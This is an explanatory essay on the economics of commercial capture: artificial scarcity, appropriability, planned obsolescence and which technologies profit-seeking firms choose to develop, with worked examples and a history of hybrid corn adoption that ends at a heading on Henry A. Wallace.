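# Whether powerful technologies are steered toward scarcity and extraction: the evidence on commercial capture, from seeds to AI

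## What the claim says and the economic terms needed to test it

Commercial capture occurs when commercial interests decide a technology's design, access or rules against the interests of the people it affects. Writers since at least the early twentieth century have argued that powerful technologies tend toward it. Their reasoning relies on commercial selection, in which the versions of a technology that earn more for their makers survive and spread, whether or not anyone intends it. A seed company earns more if farmers have to buy seed every year than if they can save their own, and a software company earns more from an app that people open out of habit, so those versions spread. Others answer that most of the value of new technology reaches the public anyway, and that profit is the reason much of that technology exists.

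The two sides often talk past each other, partly because the claim bundles together four claims:

- Selection: commerce picks the wrong versions of a technology.
- Artificial scarcity: firms withhold what could be plentiful.
- Extraction: firms take too large a share of the value.
- Regulatory capture: firms write the rules that are supposed to govern them.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A company might develop the medicine that patients most need and then charge more than most of them can afford. That would be artificial scarcity, even though the company selected the right product. A free social media app is not scarce, yet it may be a worse version than one that nobody funded. A railway could carry everyone who wants to travel and still capture nearly all of the benefit through fares.

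### Goods that cost nothing to share

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. A loaf of bread takes flour, fuel and some of the baker's time, while another copy of a computer program costs almost nothing to supply. The program is also non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and excludable, meaning that its owner can keep out people who do not pay.

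Excludability can change. CORE Econ's *Public goods and bads, open access, and shared resources* explains that engineers can invent ways to shut out non-payers, as they did for broadcasting, and legislatures can create legal barriers such as the patent, which gives exclusive ownership of an invention for a fixed period. An excludable good can still be open to everyone, as CORE Econ's free online textbook is. The same textbook calls a good artificially scarce when it is non-rival and some people still go without, either because the owner bars them or because the price is more than they would pay. Arguments about technology also cover half-idle factories and products that their makers have deliberately made worse, so it is more useful to define artificial scarcity as any limit on supply, use or quality that comes from a decision and not from the cost of making more.

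In *Endogenous Technological Change*, the economist Paul Romer described technology in general as having this mixed character, non-rival and partially excludable. He concluded that competition among sellers who all take the market price as given cannot support it. Such competition pushes the price down to marginal cost. If marginal cost is zero, so is the price, and whoever paid for the development gets nothing back.

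### A worked example

Suppose up to 100 people might use a new program. The keenest would pay almost 100 for it, the next person slightly less, and so on down to someone who would pay almost nothing. Economists write this as the demand curve P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of people who buy at that price. The example assumes that marginal cost is zero and, for now, ignores the cost of developing the program.

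If the program is free, all 100 people use it. Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its buyers minus what they pay. Here they pay nothing, so the surplus is the whole area under the demand curve. That area is a triangle with a base and height of 100, so the surplus is 5,000. Social value is the total benefit to everyone, including the maker, before subtracting the cost of development. When everyone has the program, its social value is also 5,000.

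If one company owns the program and charges everyone the same price, its revenue is P × Q = (100 − Q) × Q. Revenue is largest when Q is 50, which makes the price 50 and the revenue 2,500. The 50 buyers value the program at 75 on average and pay 50, so together they gain 1,250. The other 50 people value it at 25 on average and go without, even though supplying them would cost nothing. Economists call the 1,250 of benefit they miss deadweight loss.

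The company has collected half of the 5,000 that the program could be worth. Appropriability is the share of a technology's total value that its maker can collect as revenue. For real inventions, OpenStax's *Public Goods* estimates that perhaps half to two-thirds of the benefit goes to people other than the inventor.

Somebody also has to pay for development. If it costs 2,000, the company's revenue of 2,500 leaves a profit of 500, and it builds the program. If it costs 3,000, the company would lose 500, so neither it nor any other private firm that has to charge a single price builds the program. Yet the program would have been worth 5,000 with everyone using it, and 3,750 even at the monopolist's price, which shuts out 50 people. Every program of this kind that costs between 2,500 and 5,000 is worth building but won't be built unless a government or a donor pays, or the seller finds a way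 to collect more. Krugman and Wells describe the same dilemma in their textbook: the efficient price of an artificially scarce good is zero, while a positive price compensates the producer but leaves too few people using the product.

A price above marginal cost is therefore not by itself evidence of extraction, which means income gained by controlling access to something or exploiting dependence on it, beyond what was needed to get it made. Most of the 2,500 in the example is simply the development bill. Four ways of pricing the program, when development costs 2,000, compare like this:

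| Price | People using it | Revenue | Consumer surplus | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, with someone else paying for development | 100 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 27.64, which just recovers the 2,000 | about 72 | 2,000 | 2,618 | 382 |
| 50, the most profitable single price | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| The most that each person would pay | 100 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

Charging 50 instead of 27.64 gives the company an extra 500, which may be extraction or may compensate for the risk that development fails. If only four programs in five succeed, a company starting one expects 0.8 × 2,500 = 2,000, which equals its outlay, and the extra 500 on each success covers the failures. Someone who studied only the successful programs would mistake that 500 for extraction.

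Price discrimination, which means charging each person a different price, shows that extraction can be high even without scarcity. In the extreme case, nobody goes without, the seller would build anything costing up to 5,000, and the buyers keep none of the gain. A policy that ends scarcity could therefore increase extraction.

The example simplifies in other ways. The seller gets half the possible value, buyers get a quarter and a quarter is lost because the example uses a straight demand line. The same split appears in CORE Econ's *Gains from trade*, where a carmaker with a marginal cost of $14,400 charges $27,200 and sells 32 cars, although it could have sold 64 at marginal cost. Real demand curves bend, which changes the shares. Surplus also measures willingness to pay, which depends on income. CORE Econ cautions that the same sum can matter very differently to a rich buyer and a poor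 one. The people who drop out at a price of 50 may therefore be those who needed the product most, which matters a good deal for medicines and seeds.

Zero marginal cost is a better assumption for software than for AI, because every AI answer uses computing power. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), an economic model of automation, the AI supplier pays once for training and then a constant cost for each unit of use. It trains the AI only if its margin per use, multiplied by expected lifetime use, at least covers the training cost. The program's maker faced the same test, comparing 50 × 50 with the development cost. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) also separates the two kinds of cost, and warns against treating AI's marginal cost as zero. A cap on a subscriber's chatbot use can therefore reflect a real cost and need not be artificial.

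### From Veblen to *Power and Progress*

The complaint about restriction is more than a century old. In *The Engineers and the Price System*, the American economist Thorstein Veblen (1921) took the word "sabotage", used in labour disputes for workers going slow to raise their wages, and applied it to owners who ran their plants below capacity to hold up prices. He was writing just after the First World War, when, as he described it, whole populations lacked food, clothing and fuel while the factories that could have made them ran half idle, because full production would have pushed prices below a profitable level. Veblen did not blame the managers. Firms had borrowed against their past profits and had fixed charges to meet, so a manager who let the community's needs guide output "would probably face insolvency". This is an early account of commercial selection, in which restriction survives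 because firms that refuse to restrict go under. However, Veblen argued more from the logic of prices than from measurements, and he wrote about how much existing factories produced, with little on which technologies firms chose to develop.

The best-known statement of the opposing tradition is *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) by the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, which McCraw, in *The Creative Destroyer*, ranks with the most important works of economic history of the twentieth century. Schumpeter called it almost completely false that private enterprise is mostly a device for curtailing production, as was popularly believed. He argued that people who believed this were judging firms at a single moment and missing "creative destruction", the process over decades in which new products and methods wipe out the firms that live off the old ones. In his account, nobody would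 invest in something new if rivals could copy it at once, so innovators need patents, secrecy or long contracts, and the temporary monopoly profits that result are "prizes". A few prizes are far larger than they need to be, and they attract capital to untried ventures, where most of it earns little. Schumpeter reckoned that in the prosperous 1920s about half of American corporations made losses, no profit, or too little to have justified the effort had anyone foreseen it. This is the four-in-five calculation from the worked example, applied to a whole country.

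Schumpeter's main example was the Aluminum Company of America, the only American aluminium producer for decades. Between 1890 and 1929, the price of its basic product fell to about 12 per cent of its starting level while output rose from 30 to 103,400 metric tons. These figures do not settle much without a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened otherwise. Schumpeter complained that the company's critics assumed many competing firms would have done as well, but he could not show that they would have done worse, and he granted that nobody can run a controlled experiment on capitalism. He also conceded that many restrictive practices harm long-run output, and that his argument was not a case against state regulation as such.

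This line of thought is now close to the centre of economics. In *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave half of that year's award to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for their 1992 mathematical model of creative destruction. The Academy warned that established companies and interest groups will block innovation unless societies manage the conflicts that creative destruction causes.

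Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson shifted the older complaint from the quantity of output to the direction of innovation, meaning which technologies people develop rather than how much they spend developing them. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they attack what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that better technology eventually raises everyone's living standards by itself. Johnson told Viswanath in *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People* that the wait for higher living standards in the Industrial Revolution lasted about 120 years. Acemoglu said this was because most of the new machinery replaced workers without making the remaining ones more productive, and because Britain banned trade unions and was far from democratic. After the Second World War, by contrast, American unions accepted mechanisation and bargained for training, and wages rose with output.

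Firms sought profit in both periods, but workers fared very differently, so the profit motive alone cannot explain the bad outcome. As Acemoglu put it, "nothing in the laws of capitalism makes that necessary". This makes their position more modest than it first sounds. Noahpinion, in *Book review*, found the book's case for steering innovation away from automation unconvincing.

### What would count as evidence

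Selection is the hardest of the four parts to test because the relevant evidence concerns technologies that nobody finished developing. A rejected design usually looks worse than the winner partly because it received less money, so the winner should be compared with what the rejected design would have become after the same investment. The claim would be supported if, across many comparable projects, funding went to those with high appropriability rather than to others of equal or greater social value, as a simple model of a profit-seeking firm predicts. It would be weakened if public laboratories and charities, which do not depend on sales, chose much the same versions, or if the abandoned versions turned out not to work. Schumpeter raised this last possibility about unused patents, noting that the process may be no good and that its inventor is not a neutral judge. A well-documented history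 can show that commercial selection once led to a bad choice, but not that it tends to, because the cases people retell are the striking ones.

Testing for artificial scarcity means finding out whether someone chose to impose the limit and whether the product would exist without it. A limit can cause deadweight loss even when the product would not exist without it. The strongest support for the claim comes from cases where a maker spends money to make a product worse or harder to share, or keeps a limit in place long after recovering the cost of development. The claim is weaker where limits reflect real costs, prices fall toward marginal cost after patents expire, or free alternatives decline because nobody pays to maintain them.

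Measuring extraction requires comparing revenue with the cost of every attempt, including failures. Timing also helps distinguish extraction from fair profit. In *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*, O'Reilly (2024) accepts that an innovator's profits can be justified, but objects to what large platforms do later, once people depend on them. Such dependence can amount to lock-in, where leaving a product is so expensive or difficult that users stay even when a better one exists. If terms then worsen and no new cost explains it, extraction is a reasonable inference. O'Reilly reports that the most-clicked sponsored products on Amazon were on average 17% more expensive and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own algorithms. Amazon replied that the research overstates limited data and that it marks advertisements clearly. The figures suggest that shoppers were getting worse results,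 but they don't show how much of Amazon's income exceeded what it needed to provide the service. Evidence against extraction would be buyers keeping most of the value, ordinary returns across a whole field, or new rivals forcing prices down.

Veblen's argument included regulatory capture. His main example was the protective tariff, which raises prices for the benefit of a few industries. He also cited the costly inspection of industrial alcohol, which helped the sellers of competing engine fuels. The Irish Times' review of *Power and Progress* (2023) attributes a similar charge to Acemoglu and Johnson, that elites skew economic rules in their own interests. But Veblen's list of restrictions also includes controls on opium, poisons and explosives. Almost any rule benefits some firm, so the benefit alone is weak evidence of capture. Better evidence would show that the firms that gained had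 pressed for the rule, and that a rule less favourable to them would have protected the public equally well. Rules that legislators passed over an industry's objections, and that cut its profits, would be evidence against capture.

Schumpeter believed that a single seller can rarely exploit a market for long unless public authority supports the seller. If he was right, lasting scarcity and extraction should occur mainly where patents, licences or other laws sustain them.

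## Economic theory: which version of a technology a profit-seeking developer chooses

A company deciding what to develop compares expected revenue with development cost. Suppose a technology has social value V and development cost C, and the company can capture a share s of that value, called its appropriability. The company then earns sV − C, while society as a whole gains V − C. Ranking projects by the company's profit can give a different order from ranking them by society's gain.

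Suppose a company has one development team and two possible projects, each costing 5. Project A would be worth 100 to the public, but the company could collect only 10 of that. Project B would be worth 40, and the company could collect 20.

| | Social value (V) | Appropriability (s) | Revenue (sV) | Cost (C) | Profit (sV − C) | Net social gain (V − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 100 | 10% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 95 |
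| Project B | 40 | 50% | 20 | 5 | 15 | 35 |

The company builds B, so society gains 35 instead of 95, even though nobody has restricted supply or misled a customer.

This loss comes from the difference in appropriability between the two projects. The company prefers B because it would keep five times as large a share of B's value, while A is only two and a half times as valuable. Low appropriability alone would not cause the loss. If the company could collect 10% of either project's value, B would lose money and the company would build A. The company would also switch to A if it could collect more than 20% of A's value, or if someone subsidized A by more than 10.

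Even if a company can collect the same share of every project's value, differences in cost can distort its choice, because it pays the whole cost but collects only part of the value. If it can collect half, it would prefer a project worth 60 that costs 5 to one worth 100 that costs 30, since its profits would be 25 and 20. The second project has the larger net social gain, 70 compared with 55.

The loss of 60 also depends on the company having only one team. Both projects make a profit, so a company with two teams would build both. Commercial selection therefore occurs only when projects compete for something scarce, such as engineers, capital or customers.

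### Why inventors collect so little

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow gave three reasons to expect private firms to spend too little on research. Research is risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Information is non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others), so any price for it needlessly excludes some users. Appropriability is also often low for new knowledge, meaning that inventors can collect only part of what their information is worth.

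Information is hard to sell. Without legal protection, any buyer can reproduce it cheaply and become a competing seller. Buyers also can't judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for nothing. Patents solve only part of the problem. If a laboratory discovers that a metal resists heat, it might charge people who use the metal for that purpose, but it can hardly charge another inventor who uses the discovery as a reason to test related metals. Arrow concluded that underinvestment is greatest for basic research, which is useful only as an input to other research, so his argument concerns the direction of innovation as well as the amount.

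Arrow also compared the rewards for inventing a cheaper production method in competitive and monopolised markets. In a competitive market, an outside inventor can license the method to every firm. In a monopolised market, where Arrow assumed that only the monopolist can invent, the monopolist gains less because profit from the method partly replaces profit it already makes.

The demand curve from the earlier worked example, P = 100 − Q, shows the difference if each unit now costs 60 to make. Competing firms sell 40 units at a price of 60, and an inventor who cuts the cost to 40 can charge them a royalty of 20 a unit and collect 800. A monopolist sells 20 units at 80 and makes a profit of 400. With the cheaper method, it sells 30 units at 70 and makes 900, a gain of only 500. An improvement that costs 600 to develop would therefore be profitable for the outside inventor but not for the monopolist.

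Selling at the new cost of 40 would have raised consumer surplus by 1,000, so the outside inventor collects 80% of the possible benefit. If the invention cut the cost to zero, the most profitable royalty would be 50 a unit, and the inventor would collect 2,500 out of a possible 4,200, or about 60%. Arrow tentatively inferred a bias against major inventions.

A company with an existing product must therefore subtract any profit that a new product would take from the old one. If Project A would reduce the old product's profit by 10, A's gain of 5 becomes a loss of 5. This reasoning weakens when a rival could bring out A anyway, because the company could then lose the old profit even if it didn't pursue A. Arrow also acknowledged that a monopolist may be able to keep more of an invention's benefits, which was much of Schumpeter's case for tolerating monopoly profits.

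### Selection that nobody intends

Commerce can favour Project B even if nobody calculates sV − C. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that firms cannot reliably maximise profit because they cannot foresee the results of their actions. Profitable firms nevertheless survive while loss-making ones disappear, whatever their owners intended. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with petrol stations on only one road. Soon only the people on that road would still be travelling. If the petrol stations moved to another road, the pattern of traffic would change even though no traveller had changed course.

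Firms also copy what seems to have worked for others, so a profitable design can spread beyond the firm that found it by chance. In one of Alchian's examples, every businessman says that he does not adjust his workforce when wages rise, yet the firms that happen to use less labour become more likely to survive. Stated motives, including a founder's sincere wish to do good, are therefore weak evidence that commercial selection is absent.

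However, survival requires only positive profits. A company that built Project A would earn 5 and could stay in business, unless B's maker used its larger profits to outbid it for staff or customers. Selection also acts only on what somebody has tried, so the survivors may be far from the best that was possible, even by the standard of profit. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's article, describes how mainstream economists came to embrace it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit. Alchian was more cautious, and wrote that an economist who expected firms to converge on the best action "may be pushing his luck too far". The sV − C rule therefore predicts which projects will tend to attract money better than it describes how managers think.

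### How large the distortion might be

Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics in the 2010s and more than $30 billion on dietary supplements, for which there is little evidence of benefit. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) used this contrast to introduce a model of how far research might diverge from what society needs. In the model, scientists work on whichever of two partly interchangeable technologies is more profitable to improve.

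Two things pull the scientists away from the best mix. One is a difference in markups, a markup being the amount by which price exceeds marginal cost, as a proportion of that cost. A higher markup attracts research in the same way as higher appropriability. The other is an externality, which is a harm or benefit to people outside the sale. It changes V but leaves the maker's revenue alone. If n is the amount of technology 2 relative to technology 1, then:

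best n ÷ market n = [(μ₁/μ₂) × (1 + μ₂)/(1 + μ₁) × (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁)]ᵏ

Here μ is the markup on each technology and τ measures its harm to outsiders. The exponent k is larger when the technologies are closer substitutes, and when past progress in a field makes further progress there easier. A result below 1 means the market does too much research on technology 2.

For medicine, Acemoglu estimated markups of 170% at firms selling treatments for people who are already ill, and 46% at firms concerned with prevention. The bracket then comes to about 0.5 and the exponent to about 1.2, which gives 0.43. The best ratio of curative to preventive technology would be less than half of the market's ratio. The main estimates for three fields were:

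| Technology that gets too much research | Alternative | Source of the distortion | Best ratio ÷ market ratio | Gain from correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curative medicine | Preventive medicine | Higher markups | 0.43 to 0.45 | 5 to 6% of health consumption |
| Automation | Technology that makes workers more productive | Losses to displaced workers | 0.79 to 0.82 | About 1% of consumption |
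| Fossil-fuel technology | Clean technology | Climate damage in the US | 0.44 to 0.57 | 2 to 3% of consumption |

Only the medical estimate bears directly on appropriability. Acemoglu assumed equal markups in the other two fields, so the distortions there come entirely from harms that nobody has to pay for. The medical estimate depends on sorting listed companies into preventive and curative groups and inferring their markups from company accounts, which Acemoglu called "simply suggestive". The results make a large distortion plausible but don't establish its size.

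In the model, an early choice can also last if past progress helps later progress strongly enough. All research then ends up in one technology and stays there, even if the other would have been better. Acemoglu's estimates of this effect were below the level needed for that outcome in all three fields.

### Whether a monopolist makes products that wear out

In the 1970s the economist Peter Swan disputed a narrower complaint, that companies make products wear out early so that customers have to buy again. He argued that a monopolist has no reason to do this, because buyers who know that a washing machine will last five years instead of ten will pay less for it. If the company can double the machine's life for less than double the cost, it earns more by doing so and charging for the extra years. In Swan's model, the monopolist may still supply too few years of machine use, but it produces them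 at the lowest cost it can.

Jeremy Bulow's *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence* (1986) assumes well-informed buyers, as Swan did, but has the company choose again how many machines to make after its first sales. The company is then tempted to make more and sell them cheaply, because the existing owners bear the old machines' loss in value. Buyers foresee this and pay less at the start. Making machines that wear out leaves fewer old ones to hold down the later price.

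Bulow's numerical example again uses P = 100 − Q, now as the demand for using a machine in each of two periods. A machine costs 20 to make in the first period, however long it lasts, and 10 in the second. A company that rents out its machines makes 45 durable ones and earns 4,050. If it has to sell them and makes them all durable, it can earn at most 3,645. It earns more, 3,725, by selling 40 machines in the first period and another 35 in the second. Half of the first 40 fail after one period, even though durable ones would have cost no more to make.

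Buyers in this example nevertheless get more surplus than renters, 2,312.5 against 2,025, because the seller supplies more machines in the second period. Total surplus is slightly lower under selling, at 6,037.5 against 6,075. A move from sales to rentals or subscriptions can therefore end planned obsolescence and still leave customers worse off.

Swan's conclusion holds if the company rents out its products or can commit to limiting later production. Bulow's applies to a monopolist that sells its products, cannot make that commitment and does not expect rivals to enter. It also requires that marginal cost does not fall too steeply as output rises; otherwise, the company would make its products last too long. Both economists assumed that buyers know how long a product will last, and Bulow assumed that they can easily resell it. Neither account covers the popular version of the complaint,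 in which the company fools its customers.

Competition usually lengthens product life in Bulow's examples, because durable machines already in customers' hands reduce demand for rivals' new ones. If longer-lasting machines cost no more to make, a monopolist still makes machines that all fail after one period. With two rival firms, 60% of the machines survive past that period, and the share approaches 100% as more firms enter. These figures assume that firms compete on quantity, and competition on price can shorten product life. Firms that can agree on durability also choose shorter lives than they would separately.

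Software updates now let a company shorten a product's life after selling it. Arbuzov, Kerman and Tenev (2025), in *From Planned to Dynamic Obsolescence*, modelled a monopolist with this ability. In their model, the company shortens the product's life even though it would earn more if it could credibly promise not to, so a binding warranty could benefit it. The paper's leading example is Apple, which France's consumer watchdog fined €25 million for slowing older iPhones without telling their owners. The motive is disputed because some updates slow a phone to preserve its battery.

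### What can correct the choice

A second company could build Project A for a profit of 5, and unlike an incumbent it would have no old product to protect. Rivals who develop what others have passed over are the most direct remedy. Rivals who copy A can discourage its development, since A is not worth developing once its maker's share falls below 5%. A new company may also start far behind on A if all earlier research has gone into B. If AI makes development cheaper, more projects like A will become profitable, but a company with only one team will still prefer B.

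A company that expects repeat business can lose it by selling something shoddy, so concern for its reputation encourages quality. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a model in which short-lived products improve quality because customers have more chances to punish a bad maker. This incentive is weak when people buy only once, when defects take years to appear, or when the company will have left the market before they do.

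Price discrimination raises the share of a technology's value that its maker captures. If A's maker could charge each customer close to what A is worth to them, its share might rise above 20%, and it would then choose A. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) models a seller that cannot tell buyers apart before a sale or stop them from reselling, and so offers a range of qualities at different prices. Such a seller has a reason to keep the cheap version from being too good. Where price discrimination works, it corrects the choice of project by moving value from customers to the maker.

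Informed buyers can discourage some bad designs. Bulow remarked in a footnote that a monopolist selling to people who foresaw their own addiction would not want an addictive product, because it would lose more from the customers it scared off than it would later gain from those who got hooked. So the claim that commerce favours habit-forming products depends on people failing to foresee the habit or discounting it. Better information does little when the harm falls on others, as with carbon emissions, or when an insurer pays the bill. It also doesn't prevent planned obsolescence in Bulow's model, where the buyers already know everything.

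Governments, universities and charities can rank projects by V − C and choose A. Arrow thought that research needed such funders, and noted that they already paid for most basic research. But they have to estimate V without sales data, and Arrow thought they could probably do no better than to extrapolate from the returns on past research, as Zvi Griliches had measured them for hybrid corn. They also have biases. C. J. Hitch, in a comment published with Arrow's chapter, complained that the US Air Force had stopped testing finished prototypes and now chose aircraft from drawings, which led companies to promise too much and officials to favour the most optimistic proposals. Acemoglu assumes that private firms and scientists are best placed to experiment, but argues that governments can correct measurable distortions, such as differences in markups, without having to predict which technologies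 will succeed.

### Predictions that evidence can test

If differences in appropriability distort the choice of technology, the distortion should be worst where the best version has one of these properties:

- It copies itself. Customers who can reproduce a product can supply themselves and each other after a single sale, as farmers can with many kinds of seed. Private investment should rise when a law or a technical barrier stops them.
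- People use it once. A vaccine may earn less than a drug that patients take every day. By Swan's reasoning, though, informed buyers would pay at the start for all the years of benefit, so the gap should appear mainly where people can't afford that, don't trust the product or don't expect to need it.
- It pays off late. A patent lasts for a fixed period, so slow testing leaves less time to sell at a high price, and investors value distant income less.
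- Much of its benefit goes to people who don't buy it, as when a treatment stops an infection from spreading.

If Arrow is right, protected incumbents will also invest less than outsiders in products that would replace their own, and the gap will narrow when new competitors are likely to enter. Public and charitable funders will support more projects with high social value and low appropriability than companies do, if appropriability shapes what companies develop. If both groups choose much the same projects, the cause is probably something else, such as scientific difficulty.

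The most informative tests of the sV − C rule come from new laws or purchasing programmes that make a neglected technology easier to profit from without changing how useful it is or how difficult it is to develop. Companies should then invest more in that technology. If they don't, the rule is missing something important.

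## Crop histories: hybrid corn and seed that farmers cannot save

For thousands of years, corn farmers in the Americas saved part of each harvest to plant the following spring, so a breeder with a better variety could sell it to each farmer only once. U.S. farmers abandoned the practice within a generation as they switched to hybrid corn, which yields much less when grown from saved seed. Hybrids made up about 0.1% of U.S. corn acreage in 1933 and 96% by 1960.

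Critics see hybrid corn as a clear case of commercial selection, while many economists consider it one of the best research investments ever made. Corn is an extreme case, so we can't infer from it what companies usually do. Comparing it with wheat, whose seed farmers can still save, provides a partial check.

### How hybrid corn works

In ordinary, open-pollinated corn, the wind carries pollen from the tassel of one plant to the silks of its neighbours, so each kernel on an ear can have a different father. A field is therefore a varied population, and seed saved from it grows into much the same population the next year. Farmers improved their corn by mass selection, which meant picking the best plants or ears each season and planting their seed together.

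Hybrid breeding starts with inbreeding. The breeder covers tassels and silks with bags, puts each plant's pollen on its own silks, and repeats this for several generations. The resulting lines are uniform but weak. Sprague (1939), in *Corn Hybrids for Missouri*, reported that about half the total loss of vigour comes in the first generation, and half the remainder in each later one. Crossing two unrelated lines restores the vigour, and the best crosses outyield the original variety. George Shull and Edward East, working separately, published this result in 1908. But the weak parent plants bore so little seed that the hybrid seed would have cost farmers too much.

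Donald Jones solved that problem in 1918 with the double cross. The breeder crosses line A with line B and line C with line D, then crosses the two vigorous offspring. This last cross produces plentiful seed, which farmers plant.

Each plant in the farmer's field has two copies of every gene, one from A or B and the other from C or D, so the two copies never come from the same line. When these plants pollinate each other, every parent passes on a copy from A, B, C or D with equal chance. In a quarter of cases both copies now come from the same line, which puts the next crop a quarter of the way back to the inbred condition. If H is the hybrid's yield and I is the average yield of the four inbred lines:

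yield from saved seed = H − (H − I)/4

If a hybrid yields 40 bushels an acre and the inbred lines yield 8, seed saved from the hybrid yields 32 bushels, a loss of 20%. Sprague reported that fresh hybrid seed outyielded saved seed by 15 to 30%, so planting saved seed lowered yields by 13 to 23%.

Few farmers could make hybrid seed themselves. Producing it from inbred lines required seven separate plots, each at least 60 rods (about 300 metres) from any other corn. Someone also had to walk the rows every day to pull the tassels off the female plants, often when hay or grain needed harvesting too.

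### The argument that breeders chose hybrids for the yearly sale

In *The political economy of hybrid corn* (1986), the economist Berlan and the geneticist Lewontin argued that hybrids won because farmers had to buy new seed every year. They quoted the inventors to show that they knew of this advantage. Shull's first paper suggested that growers might find it "necessary to go back each year to the original combination", and East and Jones wrote that a seedsman could at last gain the full benefit of a new variety. Shull took no share of the profits, although Time reported that a royalty of one cent an acre would have earned him $250,000 in 1939.

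Part of the argument is about why hybrids are vigorous. East and Shull believed that vigour came from having two different copies of a gene. If so, no breeder could fix vigour in a variety that farmers replant, because free pollination would keep producing plants with matching copies. British geneticists proposed instead that a good copy masks a harmful one. In that case, mass selection could gradually remove the harmful copies, and farmers could keep the improved seed. Berlan and Lewontin wrote that geneticists had known for more than 20 years that the British explanation was correct, yet the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had not started a large selection programme. Sprague found that the most productive hybrids generally came from the most productive inbred lines, which also fits the masking explanation.

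Hybrid breeding was also slow and expensive. Twenty inbred lines allow 190 single crosses and 14,535 double crosses, far too many to test. According to Berlan and Lewontin, 52 breeders in the north-central states worked for 15 years to produce hybrids less than 10% better than open-pollinated corn. Public and private breeders had worked only on hybrids since 1921, and as late as 1955 hardly anyone had measured how much mass selection could improve corn.

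Berlan and Lewontin then worked out how much a seed company could charge. If replanting saved hybrid seed cuts a crop of 40 bushels an acre by 20%, the farmer loses 8 bushels an acre. If a bushel of seed plants 7 acres, the total loss is 56 bushels of grain, so the farmer should be willing to pay any price below the value of that grain for a bushel of fresh seed.

This ceiling assumes that the farmer's only alternative is to replant the hybrid. While neighbours still grow open-pollinated corn, the farmer can go back to that. If the hybrid yields 9.3% more, as it did in early Iowa tests, going back means losing about 3.4 bushels an acre, or 24 bushels of grain over 7 acres. The company can approach the 56-bushel ceiling only if open-pollinated seed has disappeared and no rival sells hybrids for less.

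### Whether early hybrids repaid their price

In *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn* (2008), the economic historian Richard Sutch questioned whether farmers had any financial reason to buy the first hybrids. He used trials in which volunteer farmers across 12 Iowa districts grew several varieties side by side. From 1926 to 1933, the hybrids yielded 9.3% more on average, which is about 3.6 bushels an acre at the state's average yield of 38.2 bushels, and 5.7 bushels at the 61.3 typical of the test farms.

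Hybrid seed cost about $6 a bushel in the Depression, when corn sold for 32 cents a bushel. Sutch assumed that a bushel of seed planted 2 acres, so the seed cost $3 an acre and a farmer needed 9.4 extra bushels an acre (3 ÷ 0.32) to pay for it. Hybrid corn yielded only 4 to 6 extra bushels an acre, so Sutch concluded that promotion explained the early sales better than profit did.

The result depends heavily on how many acres a bushel of seed can plant. In the published version, *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers' Adoption*, Sutch (2011) changed the rate to 3 acres per bushel and reached the same conclusion, but by a much smaller margin. Berlan and Lewontin's rate of 7 acres would reverse the conclusion.

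Planting rates in the Iowa trials help to show how many acres a bushel of seed corn would plant. Robinson and Bryan, who ran the trials, planted three kernels in each hill, or four in the north of the state (*Iowa Corn Yield Test Results for 1934*, 1935). With hills 42 inches apart in both directions, a common spacing at the time, three kernels a hill comes to about 10,700 an acre. A bushel holds roughly 80,000 kernels, enough for 7.5 acres, or 5.6 at the northern rate.

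| Acres planted per bushel of seed | Basis | Seed cost per acre | Extra bushels needed at 32 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sutch, 2008 | $3.00 | 9.4 |
| 3 | Sutch, 2011 | $2.00 | 6.3 |
| 5.6 | Four kernels a hill | $1.07 | 3.3 |
| 7 | Berlan and Lewontin | $0.86 | 2.7 |
| 7.5 | Three kernels a hill | $0.80 | 2.5 |

IAGenWeb's local history *Farming in Woodbury County* also says that a bushel of hybrid seed planted 7 to 10 acres in the late 1930s, although the kernel spacing it gives implies only 4 or 5. It adds that a bushel now plants 3 to 4 acres because farmers plant much more densely. Sutch's figure of 3 acres therefore looks like a modern rate applied to the 1930s.

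At the more likely seeding rates, hybrid seed returned slightly more than it cost. If a bushel of seed planted 7 acres, the average farmer gained about 0.9 of a bushel of corn, or 28 cents, per acre. In the district where farmers first adopted hybrids, the yield advantage was only 7%, which at the state's average yield would just cover the cost of the seed. A farmer close to bankruptcy could reasonably have decided not to buy it.

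The calculation understates the benefit of hybrids because it omits the cost of the open-pollinated seed they replaced. It also compares hybrids only with the open-pollinated varieties entered in the trials, which yielded more than the mixed samples of ordinary farmers' corn that Robinson and Bryan planted. A typical farmer who switched would therefore have gained more than 9.3%.

In *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, Meyers and Rhode (2021) objected that Sutch took the price of seed as given, even though companies set it according to market conditions. The average price at Pioneer, the leading hybrid company, fell from $10.43 a bushel for the 1930 crop to $5.41 for the 1933 crop as corn prices collapsed. It rose to $9.96 for the 1937 crop, after a severe drought increased demand. Production costs are unlikely to have changed that sharply, which supports Berlan and Lewontin's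 view that the price followed what farmers would pay.

At 32 cents a bushel, $6 was worth about 19 bushels of grain. That is a third of Berlan and Lewontin's ceiling, but nearly four-fifths of the 24 bushels an average farmer gained by using the hybrid. So for a few years, the company's revenue was close to the full value of the hybrid to ordinary buyers. A breeder who improved open-pollinated corn could have collected almost nothing after the first sale.

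### Henry A. Wallace and the public breeding programme

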